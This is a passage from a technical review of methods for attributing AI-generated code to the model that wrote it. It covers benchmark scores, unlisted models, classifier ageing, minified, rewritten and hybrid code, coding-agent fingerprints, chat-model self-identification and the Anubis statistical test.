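Training choices also change the score. On the official split of CoDET-M4, Choudhury and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.756 for a CodeBERT classifier, while Orel and colleagues got 0.648 with the same encoder. Adding an image of the compiled program raised the 0.756 to 0.802. These gains are surprising because Choudhury and colleagues trained only the layers after the encoder, while Orel and colleagues also trained the encoder. The results Choudhury and colleagues report on the C dataset are inconsistent, so the improvement needs confirmation.

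### What can explain the fall from 95%

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Classes | Models per AI class | Human code | Score | Training effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 1 | none | 95.40% accuracy | several designs compared |
| JavaScript | 20 | 1 | none | 85.95–88.5% accuracy | final layers redesigned |
| CoDET-M4 | 6 | 1 | 52% of test set | 79.35% accuracy, 0.663 macro-F1 | standard training |
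| SemEval, seventh place | 11 | several | 88.4% of training set | 0.422 macro-F1 | tuned for a competition |
| AICD Bench | 12 | 2 to 15 | about 48% of test set | 0.328 macro-F1 | same basic settings for every encoder |

(The last human share follows from the macro-F1 of 0.054 for always answering "human".)

The change of metric explains very little of the gap between the two results. Accuracy equals average recall when classes are the same size, so the C result is also an average recall of 95.4%. ModernBERT's average recall on AICD Bench, calculated from its confusion matrix, is 33.6%. Its accuracy must be higher, probably around 60%, but mainly because it recognises nearly all the human code.

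The number of classes doesn't explain much of the fall either. AICD Bench has 12 classes, and the JavaScript classifiers were still about 86% accurate with 20. Adding candidates may lower the score more when the models are already hard to tell apart, as the rough calculation with q suggests, but then the underlying problem is their similarity.

Chauhan and Nur's first result shows that imbalance can ruin a classifier. But classifiers that avoided this problem still scored only about 0.35 to 0.42 on the SemEval data, so imbalance doesn't explain most of the gap.

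Training effort explains part of the low AICD Bench result. CodeT5+ scored 0.054 there, but Ispas and Nisioi's CodeT5+ scored 0.385 on the SemEval test. ModernBERT scored 0.328 on AICD Bench, while the ModernBERT entry in SemEval ranked above an entry that scored 0.422. The test sets differ, so these gaps don't measure the effect of training exactly. They do suggest that more careful training could add perhaps 0.1 to the best macro-F1, but neither set of results suggests that it would bring the score near 0.95.

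That leaves variety within each class and similarity between classes as the most plausible large causes. A classifier trained on a family has to learn the coding patterns of several models instead of one, often from a few hundred samples per model, and some of those patterns may overlap with another family's. The good results for OpenAI fit this explanation, but recall in the other families shows no relationship to the number of models, which counts against its simplest version. Nobody has measured how different the models within each family are and compared that with the scores.

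The tests also differ in difficulty. The C and JavaScript studies most likely had programs for the same task in both training and test data, which could raise their scores. Orel and colleagues removed both exact and near duplicates from AICD Bench, and the test sets of AICD Bench and SemEval both include code from models absent from the training data. The mix of programming languages seems to matter less, since Skurla and colleagues found fairly stable results across languages, except for two with few samples.

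The published comparisons change several of these factors together, so they can't show which one lowers the score. A fairly small experiment could separate several of them. Researchers could take one model from each AICD Bench family, use equal numbers of samples, leave out the human code and train the same ModernBERT classifier. They could then add the other models, the imbalance and the human class one at a time to see when the score falls. If accuracy were already low with one model per family, variety within families could not be the main explanation.

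## Code from models that are not on the list

Nearly all the scores so far come from tests in which the true source is one of the possible answers. Outside a benchmark, a program may come from a model the classifier wasn't trained on, and a closed-set classifier will still attribute it to one of the models on its list. A high probability doesn't rule out this error, because it means only that the chosen model fits better than the others listed. Tihanyi and Cherif acknowledge that their classifier assumes every sample comes from one of its 20 models. The C and JavaScript studies also have no class for human-written code, so their classifiers would attribute it to a model.

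### What forced choice does to a label

Suppose five listed models each write 160 of a company's 1,000 AI-generated programs, and unlisted models write the other 200. The classifier correctly labels 95% of the programs from listed models and spreads its errors evenly. For each listed model, it labels 152 programs correctly and splits the remaining eight evenly among the other four labels. Each label therefore goes to 152 programs by the model it names and eight by other listed models, before counting the 200 from unlisted models.

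| How the classifier labels the 200 unlisted programs | Programs labelled A | Correct | Precision of label A | Precision of the other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the five labels | 200 | 152 | 76% | 76% |
| All as A | 360 | 152 | 42% | 95% |

In both rows, the classifier identifies the right model for 760 of the 1,000 programs, an overall accuracy of 76%. But if the unlisted programs all resemble A, most attributions to A are wrong, while the other labels are as reliable as they were on the benchmark. An investigator who doesn't know what the unlisted models are can't tell which labels to distrust.

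Experiments on ordinary text suggest that this kind of concentration is realistic. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system trained to attribute text to GPT, Claude or Gemini, and tests it on text from models outside those families. ATLAS attributed 92.2% of Grok-4.7's texts and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT, and 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo's to Claude. One possible reason is that some developers train their models on another model's output. Texts from two small models were more evenly divided. For Granite 3.0, the shares were 43.7% for Gemini, 37.7% for GPT and 18.7% for Claude.

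### Whether a new model writes like its family

Family labels might help with new models, since a classifier trained on a developer's older models should recognise a new one if they all share a style. AICD Bench tests this by including test code from models that are absent from the training data but belong to one of the 11 listed families. Orel and colleagues report an average macro-F1 of 0.149 for models seen in training and 0.046 for new ones. Random guessing scored 0.057 on the full test set.

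These figures are averages over all the classifiers in the study, including nine simple ones that used word counts or measures of syntax and scored close to zero on new models. The averages therefore don't show that what the neural encoders learned about a family was useless for its new members. If the simple classifiers scored exactly zero, the six neural encoders must have averaged about 0.115. ModernBERT did best on both new and familiar models. Results varied so much between classifiers that the standard deviation exceeds the average in both cases.

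The gap between 0.149 and 0.046 may also overstate the effect of new models. Several of the simple classifiers answered "human" nearly every time, which gives a score of about 0.054 on the full test set. Since they scored almost nothing on the part with new models, that part probably contains little or no human code. Recognising human code perfectly adds 1/12, or 0.083, to a classifier's macro-F1, and the whole gap is only 0.103. Much of the gap could therefore exist because human code, which is easy to recognise, is missing from the part with new models. Still, the encoders' average of roughly 0.115 is poor, which counts against the idea that new models inherit a single style from their family.

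The JavaScript data suggest the same thing. Tihanyi and Cherif compared programs by GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini, and the two OpenAI models were the least similar pair on all three measures. In data flow, for example, the median similarity was 0.11 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, 0.16 between GPT-5 and Gemini, and 0.31 between GPT-4o and Gemini. A classifier trained only on code from GPT-4o and Gemini might well attribute GPT-5's code to Gemini. Three models are too few to say how common this is.

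Results on text are more encouraging. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested it on three later versions of each. ATLAS learns a separate adjustment to the same language model for each family, so that the adjusted model predicts that family's text well. For a new text, it computes the probability each adjusted model assigns to each token, and limits how much any single token can affect the result.

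| Test texts | ATLAS | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of text as in training | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Same versions, new kinds of text | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Later versions, same kinds of text | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Later versions, new kinds of text | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the later versions clearly keep much of their family's style. But a change of version lowered accuracy far more than a change from news and reviews to patents and forum questions. Increasing the training set from 1,000 texts per family to about 30,000 raised ATLAS's accuracy on later versions only from 80.1% to 84.4%.

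A difference in size seems to matter much less than a difference in version. Using another collection of texts, Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on text from small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When they replaced these two in the test with versions of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy was still 99.7%.

This may explain some of the contrast with AICD Bench. The benchmark's families mix chat, coding and base models from several generations, so a new member can differ from the familiar ones in many ways at once. ATLAS's task was closer to following one product line over a few releases. But the studies also differ in method, and a family's habits may carry over better in short prose than in code. The obvious test is to train a code classifier on one Claude or GPT version and apply it to the next three, using the same programming tasks. None of the code studies here does this.

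### Ways to answer "none of these"

The code benchmarks described so far don't include "none of the listed models" as an answer, so the evidence on remedies comes from text and images. The simplest remedy is a rejection threshold τ. The classifier names the most probable model only if that model's probability is at least τ, and otherwise answers "none of these".

In the worked example, suppose a threshold rejects half of the unlisted programs and 5% of the listed ones, whether or not their labels were correct. If the unlisted programs are spread evenly across the labels, precision rises from 76% to 84%. If they all resemble A's code, the precision of label A rises from 42% to 57%. The threshold also reduces the number of correctly named programs from 760 to 722. The classifier returns "none of these" for 140 programs, 40 of which did come from listed models.

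Real thresholds can do worse than this. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on books by ten language models, leaving one model at a time out of the training data. They chose each threshold using extra books by listed models and applied it to every test book, since an investigator wouldn't know in advance which books came from unlisted models. The table gives their macro-F1 scores for models with plenty of training data. It also gives the AUROC, the chance that a random book by a listed model gets a higher confidence score than a random book by an unlisted one.

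| Method | Listed models, no threshold | Listed models, with threshold | Unlisted model, with threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of short sequences | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| BERT classifier | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The sequence counts rank listed books above unlisted ones 90% of the time, but score only 0.28 with a fixed threshold. The confidence scores contain useful information, but it's hard to choose a good threshold without examples from unlisted models. The result also varied greatly depending on which models had plenty of data (a standard deviation of 0.35), so a threshold that works for one list may fail for another.

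The thresholds barely lowered scores on books by listed models in familiar genres. In new genres, the score of DeTeCtive, a neural method that compares a text with labelled examples, fell from 0.93 without a threshold to 0.85 with one. An unfamiliar subject can lower a classifier's confidence just as an unfamiliar model can, and a threshold rejects low-confidence text whichever is the cause. For code, a threshold would probably reject some correct attributions in unfamiliar kinds of projects.

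More training data can make rejection worse. Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGhostBench*, ran a similar test on books in six languages. In English, Italian and Chinese, a neural classifier handled unlisted models worse with 10 to 30 training books per model than with one to five. They suggest that the classifier became overconfident and assigned unfamiliar texts to known classes. With more data, sequence counts became the best method for unlisted models in five of the six languages. Future work could test whether simple classifiers such as XGBoost have the same advantage on code, where encoders usually do best in closed-set tests.

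Close relatives of listed models are especially hard to reject. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a test with 17 listed image generators and 10 unlisted ones, using a threshold that kept 95% of the images from listed generators. The AUROC was 0.896. Fine-tuned versions of listed generators were the hardest to reject, and most Midjourney 6 images were accepted as coming from a listed generator when Midjourney 7 was on the list. Attributing GPT-5.2's code to GPT-5 is an error only if the label "GPT-5" refers to the specific model rather than the whole family.

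A distance method measures how well a sample fits each listed model, not only which one fits best. It stores typical examples or an average for each model and rejects a sample that is too far from all of them. TRACE, proposed by Shetty and colleagues, applies this approach to books. It uses a small language model to measure the uncertainty in predicting each next token, maps how that uncertainty changes from one token to the next, and compares the map with those of known books. TRACE handled unlisted models better than the other methods in the table. It also rejected every human-written book in a sample, while DeTeCtive scored only 0.16 on those books.

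TRACE, however, needs a lot of text. Its results levelled off at about 10,000 tokens per book, and Shetty and colleagues describe adapting it to shorter texts as an open problem. The median program in AICD Bench has about 40 lines, which would usually be a few hundred tokens.

How well a distance method works also depends on what it measures. Ko and colleagues counted a text as unmatched if none of ATLAS's adjusted models predicted it better than the original model did. By this rule, 68.2% of the texts by Falcon3 and 74.6% of those by Granite 3.0 were unmatched, but only 0.2% of those by Grok-4.7 and 0.1% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rule may mostly detect whether a text reads like the output of a recent chat model. If so, it would fail on the unlisted models that an investigator is most likely to encounter. Ko and colleagues describe model families outside the list as an unsolved problem.

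Another option is to train an explicit "other" class on code from models outside the list. The classifier could learn to recognise those models and still attribute code from a new one to a listed model. A fair test would therefore need code from models in neither the list nor the "other" class. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), which deals with images, makes the related criticism that methods with an "unknown" class focus more on classifying known generators correctly than on handling difficult new ones. It proposes training on unlabelled images collected from the wild instead. Unlabelled code is easy to find in public repositories, but some of it comes from the listed models, so treating all of it as "other" would mislabel some of the training data.

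Adding a new model to the list requires retraining the classifier. This can be fairly quick and inexpensive, since the C dataset cost about $350 to generate and its best classifier took about three hours to train on code from five models. But someone has to know that the new model exists and be able to collect its output, which may be impossible for a company's private model. Old models also have to stay on the list for as long as their code is in use, and accuracy usually falls as the list grows.

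Updating the classifier with only the new model's samples saves work but can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network gets worse at recognizing the old classes as it learns a new one. *When New Generators Arrive* (2026) studies this problem for text, starting with three to five classes and adding the others one at a time, up to a total of five language models and a human class. Retraining from scratch on all the samples avoids the problem but requires the old samples to have been kept.

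An investigator who suspects one particular model can test for it without using the list. Anubis, the statistical test by Canonne and colleagues, checks whether a collection of code came from a given model. It distinguished between models such as DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma with an AUROC of at least 0.9. The test needs about 2,000 samples from the same source and the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to them. Not every commercial service provides those probabilities, and few disputes involve that many samples known to share a source.

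### How a classifier ages

A classifier that stays the same can become less reliable as developers release new models, because the share of code from unlisted models grows. If that share is u and the classifier spreads the unlisted code evenly across its labels, the precision of every label in the worked example is 0.95 × (1 − u). This is 76% when u is 20%, 47.5% when u is 50% and 19% when u is 80%.

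The existing code classifiers are probably already well out of date. The text benchmark by Ko and colleagues includes models as recent as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but none of the code datasets that name their model versions includes any of these. The five-model test by Bisztray and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The JavaScript dataset includes small versions of GPT-5. AICD Bench was published in 2026, but its OpenAI models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, its newest Gemini model is a preview of 2.5 Flash, and it has no Anthropic models. Guo and colleagues don't give version numbers, but their benchmark dates from March 2026.

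Nobody has measured how much new code still comes from the older models, so u is unknown. It is probably far above 20% for code written in late 2026, at least when the labels name individual models. In that case, most answers from the C classifier would be wrong, however well it did on its own test set. Family labels should go out of date more slowly, to a degree that depends on how much style carries over from one version to the next.

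ATLAS comes closest to measuring ageing directly. Ko and colleagues tested three releases from each family that came after the training version, such as GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 after GPT-5. Both ATLAS and a competing method became less accurate as the releases got further from the training version. ATLAS was more accurate than the other method on every later release except the newest GPT one, where the two were within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

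The errors were also uneven. ATLAS attributed 32.5% of the later Gemini texts and 13.7% of the later GPT texts to Claude, while still recognising more than 92% of Claude's own. The test had equal numbers of texts from each family, so at most 68% of the texts labelled Claude can have come from Claude, which the recognition rate for Claude alone does not show.

Tihanyi and Cherif are also concerned that, as more online content comes from AI, new models may learn from older models' output and their styles may converge. Retraining the classifier would not fix this, because the differences between models would be shrinking. They don't measure whether this is happening.

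An old classifier may still be useful for old code. If reliable records show that nobody has changed a file since mid-2025, no later model can have written it, and a classifier's list from that time may cover most of the plausible sources.

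## Code that has been transformed, edited or co-written

Most code changes after a model writes it. A build tool may strip out the comments, another model may rewrite a function, a programmer may rename variables while fixing a bug, and a different model may write the next feature. These changes remove different traits, and researchers have tested attribution after only some of these changes, mainly the automatic ones.

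### Formatting tools and minifiers

A formatting tool standardises indentation, line breaks and brace positions but doesn't change names, comments or the order of statements. A minifier, which shrinks JavaScript files so that they load faster, also deletes comments and often shortens variable names to a letter or two. It keeps library calls, the wording of messages and most of the program's structure.

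Losing the layout probably doesn't matter much. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that whitespace alone was a poor guide to whether a file contained any AI-generated code, with an average AUROC of 0.60. Removing all formatting lowered their full detector's AUROC by only 0.035. Layout could matter more for telling models apart, which they did not test.

Tihanyi and Cherif measured how larger changes affect attribution. They used a tool called Terser to shorten the names in every program. Separately, they obfuscated the programs, deliberately making them hard to read, and then partially restored them with another tool.

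| Classifier and candidates | Original | Names shortened | Deobfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-JSA, five OpenAI models | 95.76% | 90.02% | 89.92% |
| CodeT5-JSA, ten models | 93.60% | 89.68% | 89.78% |
| CodeT5-JSA, twenty models | 85.95% | 83.61% | 79.94% |
| BERT, twenty models | 81.99% | 76.61% | 72.61% |
| XGBoost, twenty models | 75.78% | 73.29% | 72.98% |

With twenty models, shortening the names cost CodeT5-JSA only 2.3 percentage points. With five OpenAI models it cost 5.7 points and more than doubled the error rate, from 4.2% to 10.0%. (The paper's introduction gives 93% for code with shortened names, which is higher than any such result in its table.)

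Much of the surviving signal may be simpler than the structure and data flow that Tihanyi and Cherif emphasise. XGBoost used only token counts, yet its accuracy fell by just 2.5 points when the names were shortened. A model's tendency to use certain keywords, library functions and message wording must therefore account for a good part of the remaining accuracy.

### What the robustness scores measure

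The classifiers behind the JavaScript scores were almost certainly trained on the same kind of transformed code they were tested on. Tihanyi and Cherif do not say so explicitly, but they list a separate training time for each version of the code and describe redesigning CodeT5-JSA's final layers to raise its accuracy on deobfuscated code. They report no test of whether a classifier trained on original programs can attribute transformed ones.

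The results show that transformed code still contains information about its source model, but not that an existing classifier would keep working on minified code. A classifier trained on original programs has learned to use comments and descriptive names. On programs with neither, it might lose far more than two points, or attribute nearly everything to whichever model comments least. The same caution applies to the experiment in which Bisztray and colleagues removed comments from C programs, since they also list separate training times for the two versions, which suggests they trained a separate classifier on each.

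An investigator can compensate for minification by running the training programs through the same minifier, or by minifying everything before training and testing. This only works if the tool is available and its effects are repeatable. Tihanyi and Cherif leave harsher changes to future work, including rewriting a program's control flow and translating it into another language. They report that obfuscation lowers accuracy because it makes programs much longer, but they give no figures, so readers can't check their claim that accuracy "recovers substantially" after deobfuscation.

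Average scores can also hide a serious drop in detection at strict thresholds, which matters to anyone who acts only on strong evidence. When Xu and colleagues ignored code comments, their detector's AUROC fell only from 0.837 to 0.802. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human files, the share of AI-involved files it caught fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. Nobody has reported a comparable figure for attribution. None of these tests covers people deliberately imitating a model's style.

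### When a model rewrites existing code

A model that rewrites a program can change the comments, names and layout while keeping the algorithm. *Detection of LLM-Paraphrased Code and Identification of the Responsible LLM* (Park, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier can identify which model did the rewriting. Its dataset contains 4,271 pieces of human-written code from GitHub repositories created in 2019, each rewritten separately by GPT-3.5, Gemini-Pro, WizardCoder and DeepSeek-Coder.

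For both the rewrite and the human original, their classifier received ten measures of style, including the share of comment lines, average name length and how consistently the names followed one convention. The table compares its F1 scores with those of a classifier that used weighted word counts.

| | C | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten style measures | 43.1% | 39.4% | 45.2% | 42.4% |
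| Word counts | 37.3% | 35.1% | 37.4% | 37.8% |

Guessing among four equally common models would score about 25%, so the rewriting models left weak but detectable traces. The abstract reports a 15.17% improvement relative to the word-count classifier, which is an absolute gain of 5.6 points.

The short list of measures may explain part of the poor result. But Rashidi's classifier, which used a similarly short list, did somewhat better on programs written from scratch, even though it had more candidate models to choose from. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but rewritten code is plausibly harder to attribute because the rewriter starts from functions and names that someone else chose.

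The test was easier than many real cases in two ways. It supplied the original code, which an investigator often won't have. Park and colleagues also removed the quarter of rewrites most similar to their originals, in which the rewriter had presumably left the least of its own style. However, they didn't try a modern encoder on this task, and one might do considerably better.

The link between a rewrite and its original was much stronger. The same measures detected whether a program was a rewrite of a given original with F1 scores between 87.5% and 93.2%. Comparing only the syntax trees gave 87.0% to 88.2%, so much of the structure must have survived. This was an easier task, since the alternative was always a pair of unrelated programs. The link seems to hold for newer models too. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026), which compares programs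 by short sequences of their elements, reports that rewrites by all three models it covers remained detectable, though those by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were the hardest to detect.

Rewriting makes it unclear what "the source" means. Park and colleagues label code by the model that produced the final text, as attribution studies normally do. But suppose Claude writes a module and a GPT model later rewrites it. Most of the comments and names may now be GPT's, while the algorithm and the nesting of its statements are still Claude's. A classifier that relies on comments would probably attribute the module to GPT, and one that relies on structure might attribute it to Claude. Both would be partly right. Park and colleagues only had models rewrite human code, so we can't tell from their results which attribution to expect.

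### Hybrid code

AICD Bench includes a separate task with a class for hybrid code, which Orel and colleagues define as human code that a model has rewritten or completed. Their best classifier recognised 78.1% of the fully AI-generated samples but only 39.1% of the hybrid ones, and it labelled 58.1% of the hybrid ones as fully AI-generated. Anyone who used it to select AI-generated files for attribution would therefore treat more than half of the hybrid files as the work of a single model.

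The labels may explain part of this. Most of the errors came from a collection of human programs that Llama 3.3 70B had rewritten. If the model replaced every line, "fully AI-generated" fairly describes the text, even though a person devised the program. Orel and colleagues found that a mixture of styles was the main sign of hybrid code, and a thorough rewrite may leave no such mixture.

That collection was also absent from the training data, so unfamiliar code must account for some of the errors, but not all of them, because Skurla and colleagues found the same pattern on other data. Their detector did worst on hybrid code, and its most common mistake was confusing hybrid with fully AI-generated code.

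### Edits by people

A programmer who edits AI-generated code may delete comments, rename variables or replace a whole function. Unedited lines keep all their traits, so the effect on attribution depends on how much the programmer changes and where.

Human edits are harder to allow for than minifying, since an investigator can't reproduce them in the training data. None of the attribution datasets contains code from known models with a record of what people then changed. A useful experiment would give programmers code from known models to maintain, record their edits and measure how attribution accuracy falls as the share of altered lines rises. Until someone does this, scores on unedited programs provide little evidence of accuracy on code that a team has maintained for a year.

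### Several authors in one file

A classifier that gives one label to a whole file can assign that label a high probability even when two models wrote the file. Suppose A wrote 60 lines and B wrote 40, and each line shifts the log-odds by 0.1 towards its true author. The total is 60 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.1 = 2 in favour of A, or a probability of 88%. In a file five times as long with the same mix, the total is 10 and the probability is above 99.99%, although B still wrote 40% of the file. Real encoders don't simply add up evidence line by line, but they also return a probability for a label rather than an estimate of each model's share.

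The alternative is to label parts of a file. The recent work on this only separates human from AI-generated code, and even that is difficult. For *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) took Python files from GitHub, had a language model replace selected passages, and labelled every line. They did this with three models, but each finished file contains code from only one of them. The better of their two detectors reached an F1 score of 0.56 on individual lines.

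Xu and colleagues raised this to 0.625 with a method that scores every token. They trained one copy of a small code model further on AI-generated files and another on human files. The score for a token is

s = log p_AI − log p_human

where each p is the probability that one of the copies gives the token, based on the code before it. A positive score means that the token fits AI-generated code better. Further networks combine the scores into predictions for lines, blocks and whole files.

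Despite the higher F1 score, the AUROC for individual lines was only 0.589, close to guessing. Half of the AI-generated passages in those files were one or two lines long, which leaves very little evidence. On files from repositories created before 2022, the method also wrongly flagged 17.33% of lines, or about 35 lines in a 200-line file. The rate for whole files was below 1%.

Longer passages can be difficult too. In tests that included code by recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, classifying files by their average token score gave a macro-F1 of 89.1% when the model had written the whole file. This fell to 50.0% when the model had completed code that a person had started, and to 45.3% when it had filled gaps in a person's code. Labelling every file as human-written would have scored 38.6% and 39.8% on those last two tests.

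Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. A whole-file score averages a short AI passage with the human code around it, and the passage takes on the naming and layout of that code. Scoring smaller parts of the file helps with the averaging, but it can't recover the model's usual naming habits because the passage doesn't contain them.

In principle, the same design could attribute passages to models. Researchers would train one copy per candidate model and compare the probabilities for each passage, much as ATLAS does for whole texts. This might work for a 50-line function but is unlikely to work for a two-line edit, because even telling AI-generated lines from human ones is close to guesswork.

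### Code from coding agents

Coding agents use a language model to edit files, run tests and submit changes to a project, usually as a pull request. A pull request is a proposed set of changes with a title, a description and commit messages that summarise each step. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The classifier reached an F1 score of 97.2%, weighted so that common agents count for more.

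Most of that success came from how the agents described their changes. A follow-up study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed explicit signatures such as "Generated with Claude Code" and compared different parts of a pull request. On a more balanced sample, titles, descriptions and commit messages together scored 0.890, while the added code alone scored 0.589. Adding the code to the other information didn't improve the result.

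Ghaleb concludes that the agents' code is less distinctive than their writing. That may be true, but the test put the code at a disadvantage. The encoders read at most the first 4,000 characters of the added lines. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and all did poorly, but none involved training an encoder further for this task. The encoders that did well on C and JavaScript had all had such training.

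The follow-up also shows that a removable signature can easily be mistaken for part of a tool's writing style. Before Ghaleb removed the signatures, 55% of Copilot's commit messages ran over several lines, compared with only 2% afterwards. Claude Code's F1 score on text fell from 0.717 to 0.446 once all the signatures were gone. The dataset's creators had used Claude Code's signature to label its pull requests, so the higher score was partly circular.

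A correct answer here identifies the agent but not the source model, because agents change their underlying models over time. The evidence is also easy to lose, because a file copied out of the project is separated from its pull request description and commit messages, leaving only the code to examine.

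## Other evidence of which model wrote the code

Besides a trained classifier's prediction, an investigator may have a chat model's assessment of the code, a statistical comparison with one suspect model, a hidden mark planted by the model's developer, or a record that a coding tool made when the code was written.

| Evidence | What the investigator needs | What must have happened earlier | Amount of code |
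|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a strong model | Access to that model | For an exact name, the source model had been public for some time | One sample |
| Anubis test | The suspect model's probabilities and the prompt | Nothing | 1,000 to 2,000 answers to one prompt |
| Watermark | The developer's key or detector | The developer marked the output | About 200 tokens in the main tests |
| Recorded provenance | The repository and its records | A recording tool was running | One line |

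### Asking a strong model

The simplest method is to show a chat model some code and ask which model wrote it. Chat models have done worse at this than the best trained classifiers. On AICD Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than always answering "human".

The newest models do much better on prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, then asked five models to name the source of each text without a list of candidates or web access.

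| Model asked | Right developer: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google texts | Right developer: texts from the other eight | Right developer: all texts | Right exact model: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

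None of the texts were code, so the 98% for Opus 5.5 may not apply to code. Many of the cues the models cited, such as Claude's quiet endings and GPT's missing Oxford commas, rarely occur in programs. But comments contain some prose, and trained classifiers find plenty of other evidence in code. Current models might therefore do far better on AICD Bench than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

The 98% is also a recall figure, and precision could be much lower. The averages in the table imply that about 38% of the texts came from the three large developers. If every wrong answer by Opus 5.5 named one of those three, it would be right only about 43% of the time when it named one of them.

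Naming the exact model is much harder, especially if it is new. Opus 5.5 was right about half the time for the three models released before mid-2025, but never for the 24 released in 2026. Fable 5.2 was right 64% of the time for the older models, but for only one of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. Both usually named an older model from the same developer instead.

This is probably because a model must have seen text in a style along with a name to connect the two, and such text builds up online only after the named model is released. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern with human authors. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 2% of comments by Reddit users who had not posted in that forum for a year, compared with 69% for users with more than 500 posts. An answer of "GPT-5" is therefore better evidence that an OpenAI model wrote the code than that GPT-5 did, particularly when the code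 is recent.

### When one model has learned from another

Distillation means training a model on another model's output. The new model may pick up the older one's style along with its skills, so someone who identifies the style correctly can still attribute the code to the wrong AI developer.

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Desai and colleagues consider these results consistent with reports of distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu and others of distilling Claude. Elon Musk testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and a US advisory accuses Alibaba and MiniMax of distilling GPT-5.

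A simpler explanation is that a model guesses a famous name when the style is unfamiliar. This clearly happens, since Opus 5.5 also attributed 88% of the texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, despite finding few of Claude's particular traits in them. It found many more of these traits in Kimi K3's texts, including endings that return to the opening. A model might look harder for Claude's traits once it has settled on Claude, but a separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift from K2 to K3.

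The ATLAS classifier, which works quite differently, made the same mistake with Grok 4.7, though its only other choices were Claude and Gemini. The resemblance is probably real, at least for some of these models. It doesn't prove distillation, because a developer's training data can also include AI-written text from the web. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31.1% of the good-quality web text collected in August 2026. A sudden shift towards one developer's style is harder to explain by web text than a gradual drift towards every developer's style.

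The same thing could happen with code, since a model that learns programming from Claude's answers may also learn how Claude names variables and writes comments. Trained classifiers could then confuse the two models as well.

A chat model, unlike most classifiers, can explain its answer, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. When deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text, Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was too old to be AI-generated. Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. At most four of the model's verdicts on the wording changed, and at most four on the ideas, no more than when they asked again without changing the years.

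### Testing a large batch against one suspect

The Anubis test by Canonne and colleagues asks whether one suspect model wrote most of the programs in a set.

The investigator chooses two thresholds, such as 90% and 20%. The test then decides whether the suspect wrote at least 90% of the set or at most 20%. If the true share lies in between, its result carries no guarantee.

Anubis first has the suspected model write as many new programs as the disputed set contains. It then calculates how likely the model was to write each program in both sets by multiplying the probabilities of the program's tokens. Several token sequences can produce the same text. For instance, GPT-2 can write `a!=b` with three tokens or four. Anubis adds up the probabilities of only some of these sequences, so its result is a lower bound on the true probability.

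It then sorts the programs into buckets by probability. One bucket holds those with a probability between 1/2 and 1, the next those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. If the suspect wrote the disputed programs, both sets should fill the buckets in similar proportions. Suppose 60% of the new programs fall in the first ten buckets, but only 25% of the disputed ones do. If that gap of 35 percentage points exceeds a set limit, Anubis rejects the suspect.

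Two different models could still fill the buckets in the same way, so Anubis also compares individual programs within each bucket. If a program appears a times in the disputed set and b times in the new one, it contributes

((a − b)² − a − b) / (a + b)

A program that appears ten times in one set and never in the other contributes 9, while one that appears five times in each contributes −1. Anubis rejects the suspect if the total for any bucket is too high.

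A program that appears only once in total contributes 0 to this second check, so the check works only when models write the same program repeatedly. That happens with short answers to a single prompt, but almost never with long programs, for which the test would have to rely on the buckets alone.

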